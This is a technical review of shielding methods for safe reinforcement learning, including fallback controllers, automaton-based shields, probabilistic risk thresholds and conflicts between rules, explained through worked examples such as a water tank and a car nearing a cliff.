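A fallback controller can take over completely, but it must do so early enough. If a car is already too close to a wall, for example, braking won't prevent a crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced *model predictive shielding*, which lets the policy act only after checking that the fallback could still keep the system safe afterward.

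At each step, the program simulates the policy's proposed action to find the next state. From there it simulates the fallback controller for up to N steps. If the simulated system avoids unsafe states and reaches a set of states where the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely, the next state is *recoverable* and the program executes the proposed action. Otherwise the fallback controller acts for this step.

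Suppose a robot can change its speed by at most 1 per step and then moves by its new speed. It is at position 4 with speed 3, and a wall is at position 10. The policy proposes keeping speed 3, which would take the robot to position 7. Braking from there would take it to 9 and then to 10, where it would hit the wall. The program rejects the proposal and brakes now, so the robot moves to position 6 at speed 2. The policy then proposes keeping speed 2, which leads to position 8. From there the robot could brake to speed 1, reach position 9 and stop, so the program accepts this proposal, and the fallback ends after one step of braking, without having stopped the robot.

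The safety proof assumes that the system starts in a recoverable state. If the policy's action passes the check, the next state is also recoverable. If it fails, the fallback acts instead and, because the current state is recoverable, keeps the system on a path known to be safe. The proof requires an accurate model of how the system moves, and Bastani assumes that this model is known and deterministic.

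His fallback has two parts. An *equilibrium policy* keeps the robot near a safe resting point, and a *recovery policy* brings it there from elsewhere. The recovery policy can be a neural network with no guarantee of its own, because the program simulates it before using it, so a poor one makes the system more cautious but not less safe.

Bastani tested the method in simulation on a cart with a pole balanced on top. The cart had to move right at a target speed while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians of upright. The full method and a version without the recovery policy both always kept the pole within that limit, but the version without the recovery policy earned the lowest reward because it could hardly move. It accepted an action only if the equilibrium policy could keep the pole up from the next state, which confined the cart to states close to rest. The full method could accept faster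 movement as long as the recovery policy could bring the cart back to one of those states.

In these runs the unshielded policy was also perfectly safe, and it covered more distance than the shielded one. When Bastani lengthened the runs from the 200 steps used in training to 1,000, the unshielded policy's measured safety fell to almost zero, while both shielded versions stayed at 100 percent.

### When the fallback ignores the task

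A fallback that can only stop a robot can keep it safe but prevent it from doing its task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) measures the lost reward as *recovery regret*. In each state where the fallback takes over, the loss is the best total reward achievable from that state minus the best achievable after the fallback's action. Recovery regret is the average loss over the states the system visits, counting zero where the policy keeps control.

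Their alternative keeps the recoverability check but changes what runs after a rejection. A planner looks five steps ahead for the action sequence with the highest expected reward, considering only sequences that stay in recoverable states. It uses the network's estimates to value what comes after those five steps. If the planner finds no such sequence, the ordinary fallback runs.

The paper compares the two methods on eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles. According to its results table, the shield intervened about 21 times per episode with the planner and about 90 times without it, a reduction of 76 percent. (The paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1, which do not match the table.) In the hardest task, where a robot has to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls, adding the planner raised the average return from −0.9 to 13.0 for one type of robot and from 8.5 to 13.0 for the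 other. In the easiest task, which has a single wall, the planner barely changed the return.

These figures do not measure the effect of a better substitute action alone, because the networks also learned from the planner's actions during training. Planning took about 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimized code, which is too slow for many robots.

Kim and colleagues note that model predictive shielding can also intervene unnecessarily because it checks only whether the fallback could take over safely after the next step, even if the policy's own plan is safe. For example, a robot crossing a road during a long gap in traffic would fail the check if stopping after one more step would leave it in the road, even though it could safely walk on for five steps and then stop. A method called gatekeeper searches for the longest time the policy can run before a safe handover, up to a set limit. Kim and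 colleagues prove that it leaves the policy alone in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. They also describe Backup CBF, which uses simulations of the fallback to construct a barrier function and then applies the nearest permitted action, so the fallback itself never has to run.

All of these guarantees weaken when the model is uncertain. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a model learned from data and guarantees only that, at each step, the fallback will succeed with a chosen probability. The permitted failure probabilities add up over a run, so if each step is allowed a 0.0001 chance of failure, the chance of failure over 1,000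 steps could be as high as 10 percent.

The fallback can also be a learned policy. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The main policy had trained for speed without disturbances, and the fallback had trained with disturbances and less emphasis on speed. Over 100 runs at each disturbance level, the fallback raised the success rate by 6.4 percent at the middle level and 7.9 percent at the highest, though some runs still failed.

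### What each substitute assumes

Taking the next-ranked action and drawing again from the policy are the easiest methods to add, but they are only as safe as the list of permitted actions. The other methods need more knowledge of the system.

| What runs | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Next-ranked action | A network that ranks its lower choices sensibly | The same poor choice every time |
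| Redraw | Sensible probabilities for the lower choices | An occasional very poor choice |
| Fixed default | An action that is safe wherever a rule may block something | The task stops |
| Nearest permitted action | A valid h and a model of how actions change it | The system gets stuck at the edge of the safe region |
| Fallback controller | A model accurate enough to simulate it, and a recoverable starting state | Safe actions that undo progress |

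### Whether the second choice is a good one

Katz argues that hand-written rules will not make the network obsolete, because they forbid specific behavior and still rely on the network to prioritize the remaining options. That is reasonable if the network learned during training how those options compare, but training often puts little pressure on it to learn this.

The policy-gradient update that trained DeepRM shows why. Suppose the robot goes forward and does better than average. The update raises the log-probability of forward, whose gradient with respect to the three scores is +0.40 for forward, −0.25 for left and −0.15 for right. The robot tried neither left nor right, but left's score falls more because left was more likely. If training adjusted the scores directly, repeating this update would bring the scores for left and right closer together, whichever action was better.

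To learn how left compares with right, the network has to try them in this state or in similar ones. It tries them less as forward becomes more likely. Once the probability of forward reaches 0.98, a thousand visits to the state produce only about 20 attempts at anything else. Imitation learning has the same weakness, because if the expert always drove forward here, no recorded example from this state shows how left compares with right.

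Networks that estimate a value for every action, as in Q-learning, provide a better basis for choosing a replacement, provided training included enough exploration. But these estimates normally assume that every action will be available at later steps. The estimated value of going left, for example, may depend on going forward at the next step, which the rule may still forbid.

A rule may also use information that the network lacks. If only a separate sensor detects a glass door, the network still ranks left and right as though the way ahead were clear. Trusting the network's ranking of the remaining actions is easier to defend in DeepRM, because the network's input shows which slots are empty and the network had plenty of practice during training at choosing among waiting jobs.

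The published experiments do not show how much the choice of replacement action matters. Katz's DeepRM and Custard examples demonstrate how to write the rules but do not measure the quality of the replacement actions. Alshiekh and colleagues found that, in a larger grid world, a robot that offered three ranked actions and received no penalty for unsafe choices learned the best path, while robots that offered one action settled on a worse path. But these robots were still learning, and a longer list also let them learn from more actions per step.

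In a survey, Krasowski and colleagues compared three methods on a simulated quadrotor, averaging over five learning algorithms. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones did better than taking the nearest safe action or restricting the choice in advance. Random replacement does not use the network's preferences, so those preferences were evidently not essential in this task. These networks, too, had trained with the safeguard running. The survey also reports that Ceusters and colleagues got better results in energy management from a failsafe controller than from random safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear how much the replacement strategy matters, especially in more complex tasks.

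A more direct test would be to block a trained policy's top choice in many simulated states and run each remaining action from the same state. If the policy's second choice did no better than a random permitted action, there would be little reason to prefer it to a well-designed fallback.

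## Rules that look ahead

Alshiekh and colleagues use the rule "never drive over the cliff" to explain why a shield has to plan ahead. The rule forbids only actions that take the car over the edge, and by then it may be too late to brake. The car must slow down long before that point.

Suppose the car moves like the robot that had to brake for a wall. At each step it changes its speed by at most 1, then moves a number of squares equal to its new speed, which can be at most 4. The car is at speed 4 with five squares left before the edge. Braking to 3 leaves two squares and keeping speed 4 leaves one, so a rule that checks only the next step permits both, even though the car will go over the edge either way. If it brakes as hard as possible, it still moves three squares, then two, then one, which is one more than it has.

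Model predictive shielding would also catch this problem in time, but it relies on one particular fallback controller. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues are more permissive because they allow an action if there is some way to keep the system safe afterward. A program computes this for every state in advance.

### Finding the states that are already lost

The usual method works backward from the states that break a rule. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) describe it as a short loop in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. The program starts with all the states that break no rule. It discards every state in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this until a round discards no states.

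The car's state consists of its speed and the number of squares left. The table shows how many squares are left in the states that each round discards.

| Round | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 2 | none | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | none | none | 5 |

A fourth round discards nothing, so the remaining states form the *winning region*. In this region the car has at least one square left at speed 2, three at speed 3 and six at speed 4. At speeds 0 and 1 it can always stop in time.

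The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the car in the winning region. With seven squares left at speed 3, accelerating would leave three squares at speed 4, where the car needs six, so the shield forbids it. Keeping speed 3 leaves four squares, which is enough. With five squares left, keeping speed 3 would leave only two, so the car has to brake. All the planning happens beforehand, and the shield only looks up the permitted actions while the car drives.

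### How a program builds a shield

The car's next state depended only on its own action. In most systems, the next state also depends on the surroundings, which the designer cannot predict exactly. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore treat safety as a game against the environment. Their construction has five steps.

The designer writes the safety rules in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". A program translates the rules into an *automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states. At each step the automaton reads an observation and an action and moves to a new state. Some states count as safe, and a run that leaves them has broken a rule. The state serves as a memory, so the automaton can enforce a rule such as "the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps".

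A second automaton models how the environment can behave. It reads the same observations and actions, and it leaves its own safe states if the designer considers that sequence of observations and actions impossible. This model can be coarse. In one test with a simulated car driving around a block, the shield's only input was which side of the car was less than 60 pixels from a wall. The model needs no probabilities or rewards, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do.

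The program combines the two automata into a game. Each state of the game pairs a state of the specification with a state of the model. At each turn, the environment picks an observation, the system picks an action, and both automata move. The system loses if it breaks the specification while the environment is still behaving as the model allows.

The program finds the winning region with the backward loop. The loop discards a game state if the environment can pick an observation for which no action leads to a remaining state.

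**The permitted actions.** Write W for the winning region and δ(g, l, a) for the state that follows game state g after observation l and action a. The shield then permits

{a : δ(g, l, a) is in W}

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of the resulting shield. The first, *correctness*, means that no run under the shield breaks the specification and that the shield always permits at least one action. If the system starts in the winning region, every permitted action keeps it there, and the region is defined so that such an action exists whatever the environment does next.

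*Minimal interference* means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, the action would create a risk of breaking the specification whatever the agent did afterward. The proof constructs this environment by giving a positive probability to everything the model allows.

### The water tank

Their running example is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 liters. The controller opens and closes an inlet valve. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 liters a second and a closed one lets in nothing. Users draw between 0 and 1 liter a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, which in the paper's model means that the level must stay between 1 and 99. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For closing, the rule is

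G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))

If the valve is open now and closed in the next second, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. A matching rule applies when the valve opens.

The specification's automaton must track whether the valve is open or closed, and whether it has been that way for one second, two, or at least three. The model tracks the level. The combined game has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second.

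The limits follow from the worst case. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow. If 2 liters a second come in and nobody draws any water, the level rises by 6 liters. The highest level at which the valve may open is therefore 93:

93 + 3 × 2 = 99

Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds without inflow. If users draw 1 liter a second, the level falls by 3 liters, so the lowest level at which the valve may close is 4:

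4 − 3 × 1 = 1

This second limit applies only to closing the valve, so the shield doesn't have to open it as soon as the level falls below 4. A valve that has been closed for at least three seconds may stay closed for another second if the level is at least 2. Opening it at level 1 is still soon enough, because an open valve lets in at least as much water as users can draw. Alshiekh and colleagues state the limits of 93 and 4, and the other two in the table follow from the same arithmetic.

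| Valve has been | Action | Worst case | Permitted if the level is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | Open it | +2 liters a second for 3 seconds | 93 or less |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | Close it | −1 liter a second for 3 seconds | 4 or more |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | Leave it open | +2 liters in 1 second | 97 or less |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | Leave it closed | −1 liter in 1 second | 2 or more |

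A programmer could write these limits by hand as ordinary blocking rules, but the hard part is getting the numbers right. For more complicated specifications, the shield's behavior can also be much harder to summarize.

The shield's interference is minimal only relative to its model. If the users of a particular tank never draw more than half a liter a second, closing the valve at level 3 would be safe, since the level could fall no lower than 1.5. The shield still blocks this action because the model allows for a draw of a full liter a second.

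### What the guarantee rests on

Suppose the water pressure rises and the valve starts letting in 4 liters a second. The controller opens it at level 93, as the shield permits, and nobody draws any water. The level reaches 97 after one second and 101 after two, and the tank overflows.

The reading of 97 already contradicts the model, in which the level can rise by at most 2 liters a second. In the game, this moves the play into what Alshiekh and colleagues call a *paradise state*, which the construction counts as won no matter what happens afterward. The shield therefore permits every action from then on, even though closing the valve at 97 would have prevented the overflow.

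The construction has to count such cases as won. Otherwise, the environment could win any game by doing something impossible, and there would be no winning region. A designer could have a fallback controller take over when the system reaches a paradise state, but that may be too late. If the valve is already open and the level is at 97, one second of inflow at 4 liters causes the overflow at the same time as the first contradictory reading.

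A faulty sensor can cause an accident even when its readings fit the model. Suppose a gauge always reads 5 liters too low. The tank holds 95 liters, the gauge shows 90, and the shield lets the controller open the valve. Over the next three seconds the gauge shows 92, 94 and 96, as the model predicts, while the true level rises to 97, 99 and then 101. The proof of correctness assumes that the shield receives accurate observations.

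The experiments mostly avoid this problem. In a test with the Atari game Seaquest, the network received only images of the screen, but the shield received data directly from the simulator, including the submarine's depth, its remaining oxygen and the number of divers it had picked up. A shield on a real submarine would have to rely on instruments, which can be wrong. Software can introduce the same kind of error. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a toolkit that builds shields and attaches them to standard training programs. Its users generally have to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, and a mistake in that function can give the shield the wrong state.

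Like any veto, the shield enforces only what the designer wrote down. The tank's specification covers the level and the valve but not the temperature, so a controller could fill the tank with cold water without breaking a rule. The rule about bombs, as written, allows a robot to step off and come straight back.

### Allowing some risk

When outcomes depend on chance, a shield that rules out any risk of an accident can block almost every action. A robot on a slippery floor might have a tiny chance of sliding into a pit from nearly any square. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested such a shield in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. It allowed only 2 percent of the actions proposed by an agent that optimized solely for reward.

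*Probabilistic shields* permit an action if its risk is low enough. They need a model with probabilities, usually a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. TempestPy defines the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = sum of P(s, a, s′) · m(s′) over all next states s′

Here m(s′) is the probability of an accident from s′ onward if the agent takes the safest action at every later step. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action meets the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones.

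Other shields use a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one available in the same state. The safest action always passes, so at least one action remains.

Pranger and Könighofer tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on a grid where the robot crosses slippery tiles next to lava. On these tiles it slips north or south with probability 0.1, depending on how the tile tilts. Both shields kept the robot away from the lava, apart from a few accidents, and it reached high reward early in training. Without a shield, the robot also learned to reach the goal reasonably well, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second test, a patrolling opponent tried to catch the robot. The shield used a threshold of zero and allowed for the worst moves the opponent could make. The robot learned to avoid the opponent persistently.

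### Small risks add up

A threshold of 0.001 limits the risk of each action, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterward. But the agent may instead take another permitted risk at the next step, so the probability of an accident over a whole run can exceed 0.001. These risks add up, as they do with a fallback controller that may fail at each step. If a robot always has a perfectly safe path but takes a shortcut with a 1 percent chance of an accident at each of 100 steps, every shortcut passes a threshold of 0.01, yet the total risk is about 63 percent.

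Heck and colleagues give a short example, which can be pictured as a robot that meets three patches of ice. It falls with probability 0.1 on each patch it crosses. It can walk around the first two but has to cross the third, so the lowest possible risk is 0.1 and the highest is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Suppose the designer wants a total risk of at most 0.2. At the first patch, the risk of crossing is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, assuming the robot walks around the second. If it reaches the second patch without falling, the risk of crossing from there on is also 0.19. A shield with a threshold of 0.2 therefore permits both crossings, which brings the total risk to 0.271.

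One remedy is to keep a running total of avoidable risk. Before the first patch, the robot is allowed 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 of avoidable risk. Crossing the patch uses up 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09. Crossing the second patch would add another 0.09 multiplied by the 0.9 probability of getting that far, or 0.081. The total would be 0.171, which is above the 0.1 allowed, so the shield makes the robot walk around.

The running total can still fail, because a shield observes only one of the paths that a policy might take. In another of their examples, chance sends an agent left or right with equal probability, and on each side it can choose a safe action or a fatal one. The designer accepts a total risk of 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action on only one side meets this limit, but a policy that chooses it on both sides always ends in an accident. When the agent goes left and proposes the fatal action,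 the shield cannot tell what the agent would have done on the right. Blocking the action may interfere with an acceptable policy, but permitting it on both sides lets the unacceptable policy through.

Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both guarantee the limit and avoid blocking policies that already meet it. At a limit of 0, a shield can do both, as Alshiekh and colleagues had already proved.

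A cautious shield could assume that the agent does the worst possible thing on every path it didn't take. This gives a guarantee, but in the experiments such a shield permitted no choices beyond those allowed by a shield that accepts no risk. Heck and colleagues therefore build a list of permitted choices from logs of what the agent tends to do. They start from the shield that accepts no risk, go through the recorded choices one by one, and add a choice only if the riskiest policy that the longer list permits would still meet the limit. In the example, the shield might add the fatal action on the left and then have to refuse the one on the right.

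The table shows three of the tests with an agent that ignores safety. Each cell gives the probability of an accident and, in parentheses, the share of the agent's actions that the shield permitted.

| Task | Limit | No risk accepted | Threshold per action | List built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 20% | 0% (2%) | 12.5% (74%) | 12.5% (97%) |
| Power management | 5% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 5.0% (85%) |
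| Drone delivery | 20% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) |

In the last two tasks the per-action threshold blocked nothing, so the agent was as dangerous as it was without a shield. The lists built from logs stayed within the limit every time, and in two of the three tasks they permitted far more than the strictest shield.

The shield can also build its list while the agent runs, but it must add choices only after a run ends. If it added them during a run, it would permit the fatal action on whichever side the run takes.

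### How far ahead to look

Calculating the risk of every action in every state in advance takes a long time in a large environment. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that calculates risk during operation, and only for states the agent may soon reach. For example, a service robot traveling down a corridor doesn't have to choose a direction until the corridor ends. While it travels, the program calculates the probability of an accident within the next k steps for each direction it could take there, allowing for everything other moving agents might do in the meantime.

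The computation has no guaranteed maximum time, so the robot must be able to wait if it reaches a decision before the computation finishes. A limit of k steps also brings back the problem of the cliff, because an action can look safe for k steps and still lead to a state where every option is dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the distance between any two neighboring decisions.

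Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of how far ahead a shield looks. In their crossroads task, the agent chooses between two roads at the start and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but risks an accident. When the shield looked between 6 and 75 steps ahead, the agent learned to take the dangerous road, and 40.1 percent of its runs ended in an accident, the same share as without a shield. When the shield looked 100 steps or more ahead, the agent took the safe road and had no accidents.

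In another task, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in, looking further ahead had a gradual effect. As the look-ahead grew from 6 steps to 100 and then 200, the share of unsafe runs fell from 47.1 percent to 4.0 and then 1.5 percent, and the average reward fell from 24.6 to 8.3 and then 1.2. The longer look-ahead made the agent safer mostly by keeping it away from places where it could collect rewards.

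### When the probabilities are estimates

A designer rarely knows the exact probability that a robot will slip. The usual estimate is the share of trials in which it slipped, but this can be badly wrong when there are few trials. If a robot crosses a patch of ice 100 times without slipping, the estimate is zero, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0 to about 3.6 percent. After 1,000 crossings without a slip, the upper end is still about 0.37 percent.

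In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build shields from such intervals. Their program plans for the worst combination of probabilities the intervals allow. It makes the intervals wide enough that, with a chosen confidence (95 percent in the experiments), they all contain the true probabilities at once. If they do, the total risk stays below the designer's limit.

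The method limits the total risk by giving the agent a *violation budget*, the probability of an accident it is still allowed. With each action, the agent also decides how much budget to pass on to each possible next state. A state in which an accident occurs must receive a budget of 1, and every other state must receive at least the risk that is unavoidable from there. The average of these amounts, weighted by the probability of each next state, may not exceed the current budget.

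For the robot on the ice, with known probabilities and a budget of 0.2, crossing the first patch requires

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.2

where v is the budget left at the second patch. This gives v ≤ 0.111. Crossing the second patch would also use up at least 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the robot has to walk around it. If it walks around the first patch instead, it arrives at the second with the full 0.2 and may cross.

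Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, when the model describes every state in full, their shield guarantees the limit and still allows every policy that meets it under the worst probabilities. This is compatible with the impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues because the two kinds of shield receive different information. In the example with the two sides, an agent with a violation budget has to divide the budget before chance sends the agent left or right. If it assigns a budget of 1 to the left, it has nothing for the right. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield receives this division, which is the part of the plan that was missing in the impossibility proof. The policy has to produce the division along with its actions, which an ordinary finished network does not do.

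They compared their robust shields with shields that treat the estimated probabilities as exact, on media streaming, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman. With small and moderate numbers of samples, the shields based on plain estimates often missed the required level of safety, although they earned high rewards. The robust shields met that level but earned less when data was scarce. With too few samples, the intervals were so wide that the program could not build a robust shield. Each safety measurement used only 15 runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measured rates.

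No number of trials can show that an event is impossible. The program therefore needs, in advance, either a list of the possible transitions or an assumed minimum for their probabilities. If a possible transition is rarer than that minimum, the guarantee no longer holds.

Brorholt and colleagues collect their data during operation. Their program starts with a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities, counts what happens as the agent acts, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 runs. They tried a cautious and an optimistic reading of the intervals. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent, the cautious shield blocks the action and the optimistic one permits it.

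The cautious reading did not always lead to safer behavior. In a task where one aircraft must avoid another, the agent found an imperfect route early and gathered a lot of data on it. The intervals for that route narrowed, while those for unexplored routes stayed wide. The shield then kept the agent on the familiar route, even though a safer one might have existed. The agent also took a random action, unchecked by the shield, at 5 percent of its steps to collect data beyond what the shield permits. The method therefore reduces accidents during learning but does not rule them out. The shield also applies its threshold to each action separately and ignores risks already taken, so it does not limit the total risk of a run.

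### When the rules change during operation

The rules can also be incomplete when the system starts. A robot exploring an unfamiliar building must not hit any obstacle, but it learns where each obstacle is only when its sensors detect it, and each new obstacle adds a rule. Corsi and colleagues point out that preparing a separate shield for every combination of obstacles is infeasible, since 20 possible obstacles have more than a million combinations. Computing a new shield from scratch each time can take too long.

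One method computes a shield in advance for each possible obstacle. When the robot discovers several obstacles, the program combines their shields. This takes an extra step, because an action that is safe for each obstacle separately can still lead to a dead end when all of them are present. In robot experiments, preparing the shields took a few minutes. Each update during operation took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. A few seconds may still be too long for a robot that has to keep moving.

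To keep the robot safe between updates, the shield treats everything beyond sensor range as an obstacle. The robot can therefore always stay within the area it has already observed, even if the program finds no new shield for some time. It keeps using the old shield until the program finds a new one whose winning region contains the robot's current position. This protects the robot from undiscovered obstacles, as long as they do not move.

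## When the rules conflict or leave no action

When any rule can veto an action, a few sensible rules can together block every action. Katz gives an example with two rules that different programmers wrote for his two-output network. The forcing rule blocks y1 when x1 is positive and x2 is smaller than x1. After three y2 choices in a row, the variety rule blocks y2 once. If the input stays at (2, 1), the system selects y2 three times, and then both outputs are blocked.

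A *deadlock* occurs when the rules forbid every action. Katz's program stops when it reaches one. If a program instead blocks actions by setting their scores to minus infinity, a deadlock makes every term in the softmax sum zero, so the program has to divide zero by zero.

A system can also lose *liveness*, which means it keeps running but never reaches its goal, as happened at the railway crossing when the second freight train never came. This is harder to notice than a deadlock because the system always has an action available.

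### Pancakes without blueberries

Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues describe a behavioral program that mixes pancake batter. One b-thread requests n portions of dry mixture and another requests n portions of wet mixture, in any order. A dry portion raises the thickness by 1 and a wet portion lowers it by 1. A rule keeps the thickness between −b and b to protect the mixer.

Another b-thread requests adding the blueberries, and two rules restrict when this can happen, to keep the blueberries from bursting. The quantity rule blocks the addition until 75 percent of the batter is in the bowl. The thickness rule blocks it unless the thickness is below zero, meaning the bowl has received more wet portions than dry ones.

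Suppose n is 4, so there are eight portions and the quantity rule stops blocking after the sixth. The table shows the thickness after each portion for two orders. It treats each portion and its effect on thickness as a single step.

| Portions added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, dry first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternating, wet first | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
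| Quantity rule allows blueberries | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

If a dry portion comes first, the blueberries stay out for the whole run. If a wet portion comes first, they can go in only after the seventh of the eight portions, and only if the last portion is dry. If the engine adds that last portion before the blueberries, the thickness returns to zero and the blueberries stay blocked permanently. Half of the 70 possible orders end with a wet portion, so those orders never allow the blueberries.

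Each rule lifts its block at some point in many of these runs, but the two blocks may never be lifted at the same time. In this program the mixing ends with the blueberry request still pending, so a search for deadlocks would find the problem. If another b-thread kept requesting a stir, the program would run forever without adding blueberries, and the same search would miss the problem.

The programmer could prescribe an order, but this becomes difficult in larger systems, for example when the mixtures are not always ready. Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues instead trained a network to choose the events. It received a reward of −0.0001 at each step while the blueberries still had to be added, and 1 once they had been. For n between 200 and 500, it found a valid order in 15 to 20 seconds. A program that searched the states directly took between 123 and 927 seconds but used less than a tenth of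 the memory. Training stopped as soon as the network produced one valid sequence, so the experiment does not show how the network would perform if a portion arrived late.

### Why safe sets must be computed together

Shields that look ahead can conflict too. Suppose a delivery robot can either wait or enter a junction where it can neither wait nor turn back. Exit a leads into a room closed to robots, and exit b leads to a staircase. A staircase shield allows only a, and a closed-room shield allows only b, so together they block both exits.

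| Robot's position | Staircase shield allows | Closed-room shield allows | Both allow | A joint shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the junction | enter, wait | enter, wait | enter, wait | wait |
| At the junction | a | b | nothing | nothing |

Each shield correctly treats the junction as safe under its own rule, because one exit satisfies that rule, but no exit satisfies both rules. A program that computes the winning region for both rules together discards the junction in its first round, and the resulting shield blocks the robot from entering it.

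The winning region for two rules together lies inside the overlap of their separate winning regions and can be smaller than that overlap. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, call two shields compatible if they share at least one allowed action in every state. If each shield blocks no more than necessary, the designer only has to check the states in the overlap. If every state there has a shared action, the designer can allow only the shared actions, since each of these leads to another state in the overlap. Otherwise, the designer needs a joint shield.

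The test has to cover all these states because two shields can agree for several steps before they conflict. Suppose the car approaching the cliff now has brakes that can stop it at once, but a comfort rule limits changes of speed to 1 per step. The car is at speed 4 with five squares left.

| Speed | Squares left | New speeds the cliff shield allows | New speeds the comfort rule allows | Both allow |
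|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0 to 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 1 or 2 | 2, 3 or 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2 or 3 | nothing |

The car brakes as hard as the comfort rule allows, and two steps later it has no permitted speed.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) computes joint shields for limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Speed depends on two successive positions, acceleration on three and jerk on four, so the shield has to store past positions, and the number of possible histories grows quickly. The program uses the same backward loop as for single states to discard histories from which the shield can no longer guarantee that the limits will be met.

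Cano and colleagues save time by adding one kind of limit at a time. A history that is lost under the speed limit is still lost when the acceleration limit is added, so the program can discard it early. On a grid of 470 by 120 positions, the earlier limits removed about 90 percent of the candidates, and the stepwise method took 19.1 seconds, compared with 48.1 seconds for applying all the limits at once. On a grid of 540 by 120, the stepwise method took 24.3 seconds, while the all-at-once method exceeded the 60-second time limit. With a higher top speed and looser limits, the early steps removed nothing and both methods ran out of time.

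### An action that no rule may block

If all the programmers who write rules for DeepRM agree never to block "pass", which Katz's rule for empty slots also allows, the scheduler always has at least one action and nobody has to compute a joint shield. This works better for a job scheduler than for a moving vehicle, which may have no default action that is safe in every situation.

The agreement also excludes some useful rules, such as the one that blocks "pass" when jobs are waiting and the cluster is idle. That rule and the empty-slot rule always leave the waiting jobs available. But if a third programmer blocks jobs from users who have spent their monthly budget, and the only job waiting for an idle cluster belongs to such a user, the three rules block every action. Dropping the rule against idling removes the deadlock, but then the network may pass forever while other jobs wait.

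### Ranking the rules

Programmers can also rank the rules and have the program drop them, lowest-ranked first, until an action is allowed. If Katz's forcing rule ranks above the variety rule, the program drops the variety rule and selects y2 a fourth time.

If rules only block actions, a new rule cannot undo an old one. Ranking the rules weakens this advantage, because a new high-ranked rule can cause the program to ignore an older rule that it previously always obeyed. The programmer therefore has to check the older rules again after adding a new one.

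A ranking also works better with a joint shield. Suppose the car is at speed 4 with six squares left, and the cliff rule ranks above the comfort rule. Without a joint shield, the car may keep speed 4, which leaves two squares. It must then brake to 2 or less in one step, which breaks the comfort rule. A joint shield would have made the car slow by 1 at every step from the start, which satisfies both rules. The program would then need the ranking only in states where no sequence of actions can satisfy both.

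### Rules with exceptions

A *defeasible* rule applies unless there is a reason to set it aside. For example, a rule against stopping on the road might not apply when a pedestrian is ahead. Exceptions can have their own exceptions, which bring the original rule back into force.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) applies such rules with a program called a normative supervisor. The supervisor translates the current state and the rules into defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions that allows exceptions. A theorem prover then derives what the agent may do. In this paper, the supervisor uses these results during training to decide when to punish the agent. Punishment alone cannot cause a deadlock, but it also cannot rule out a violation.

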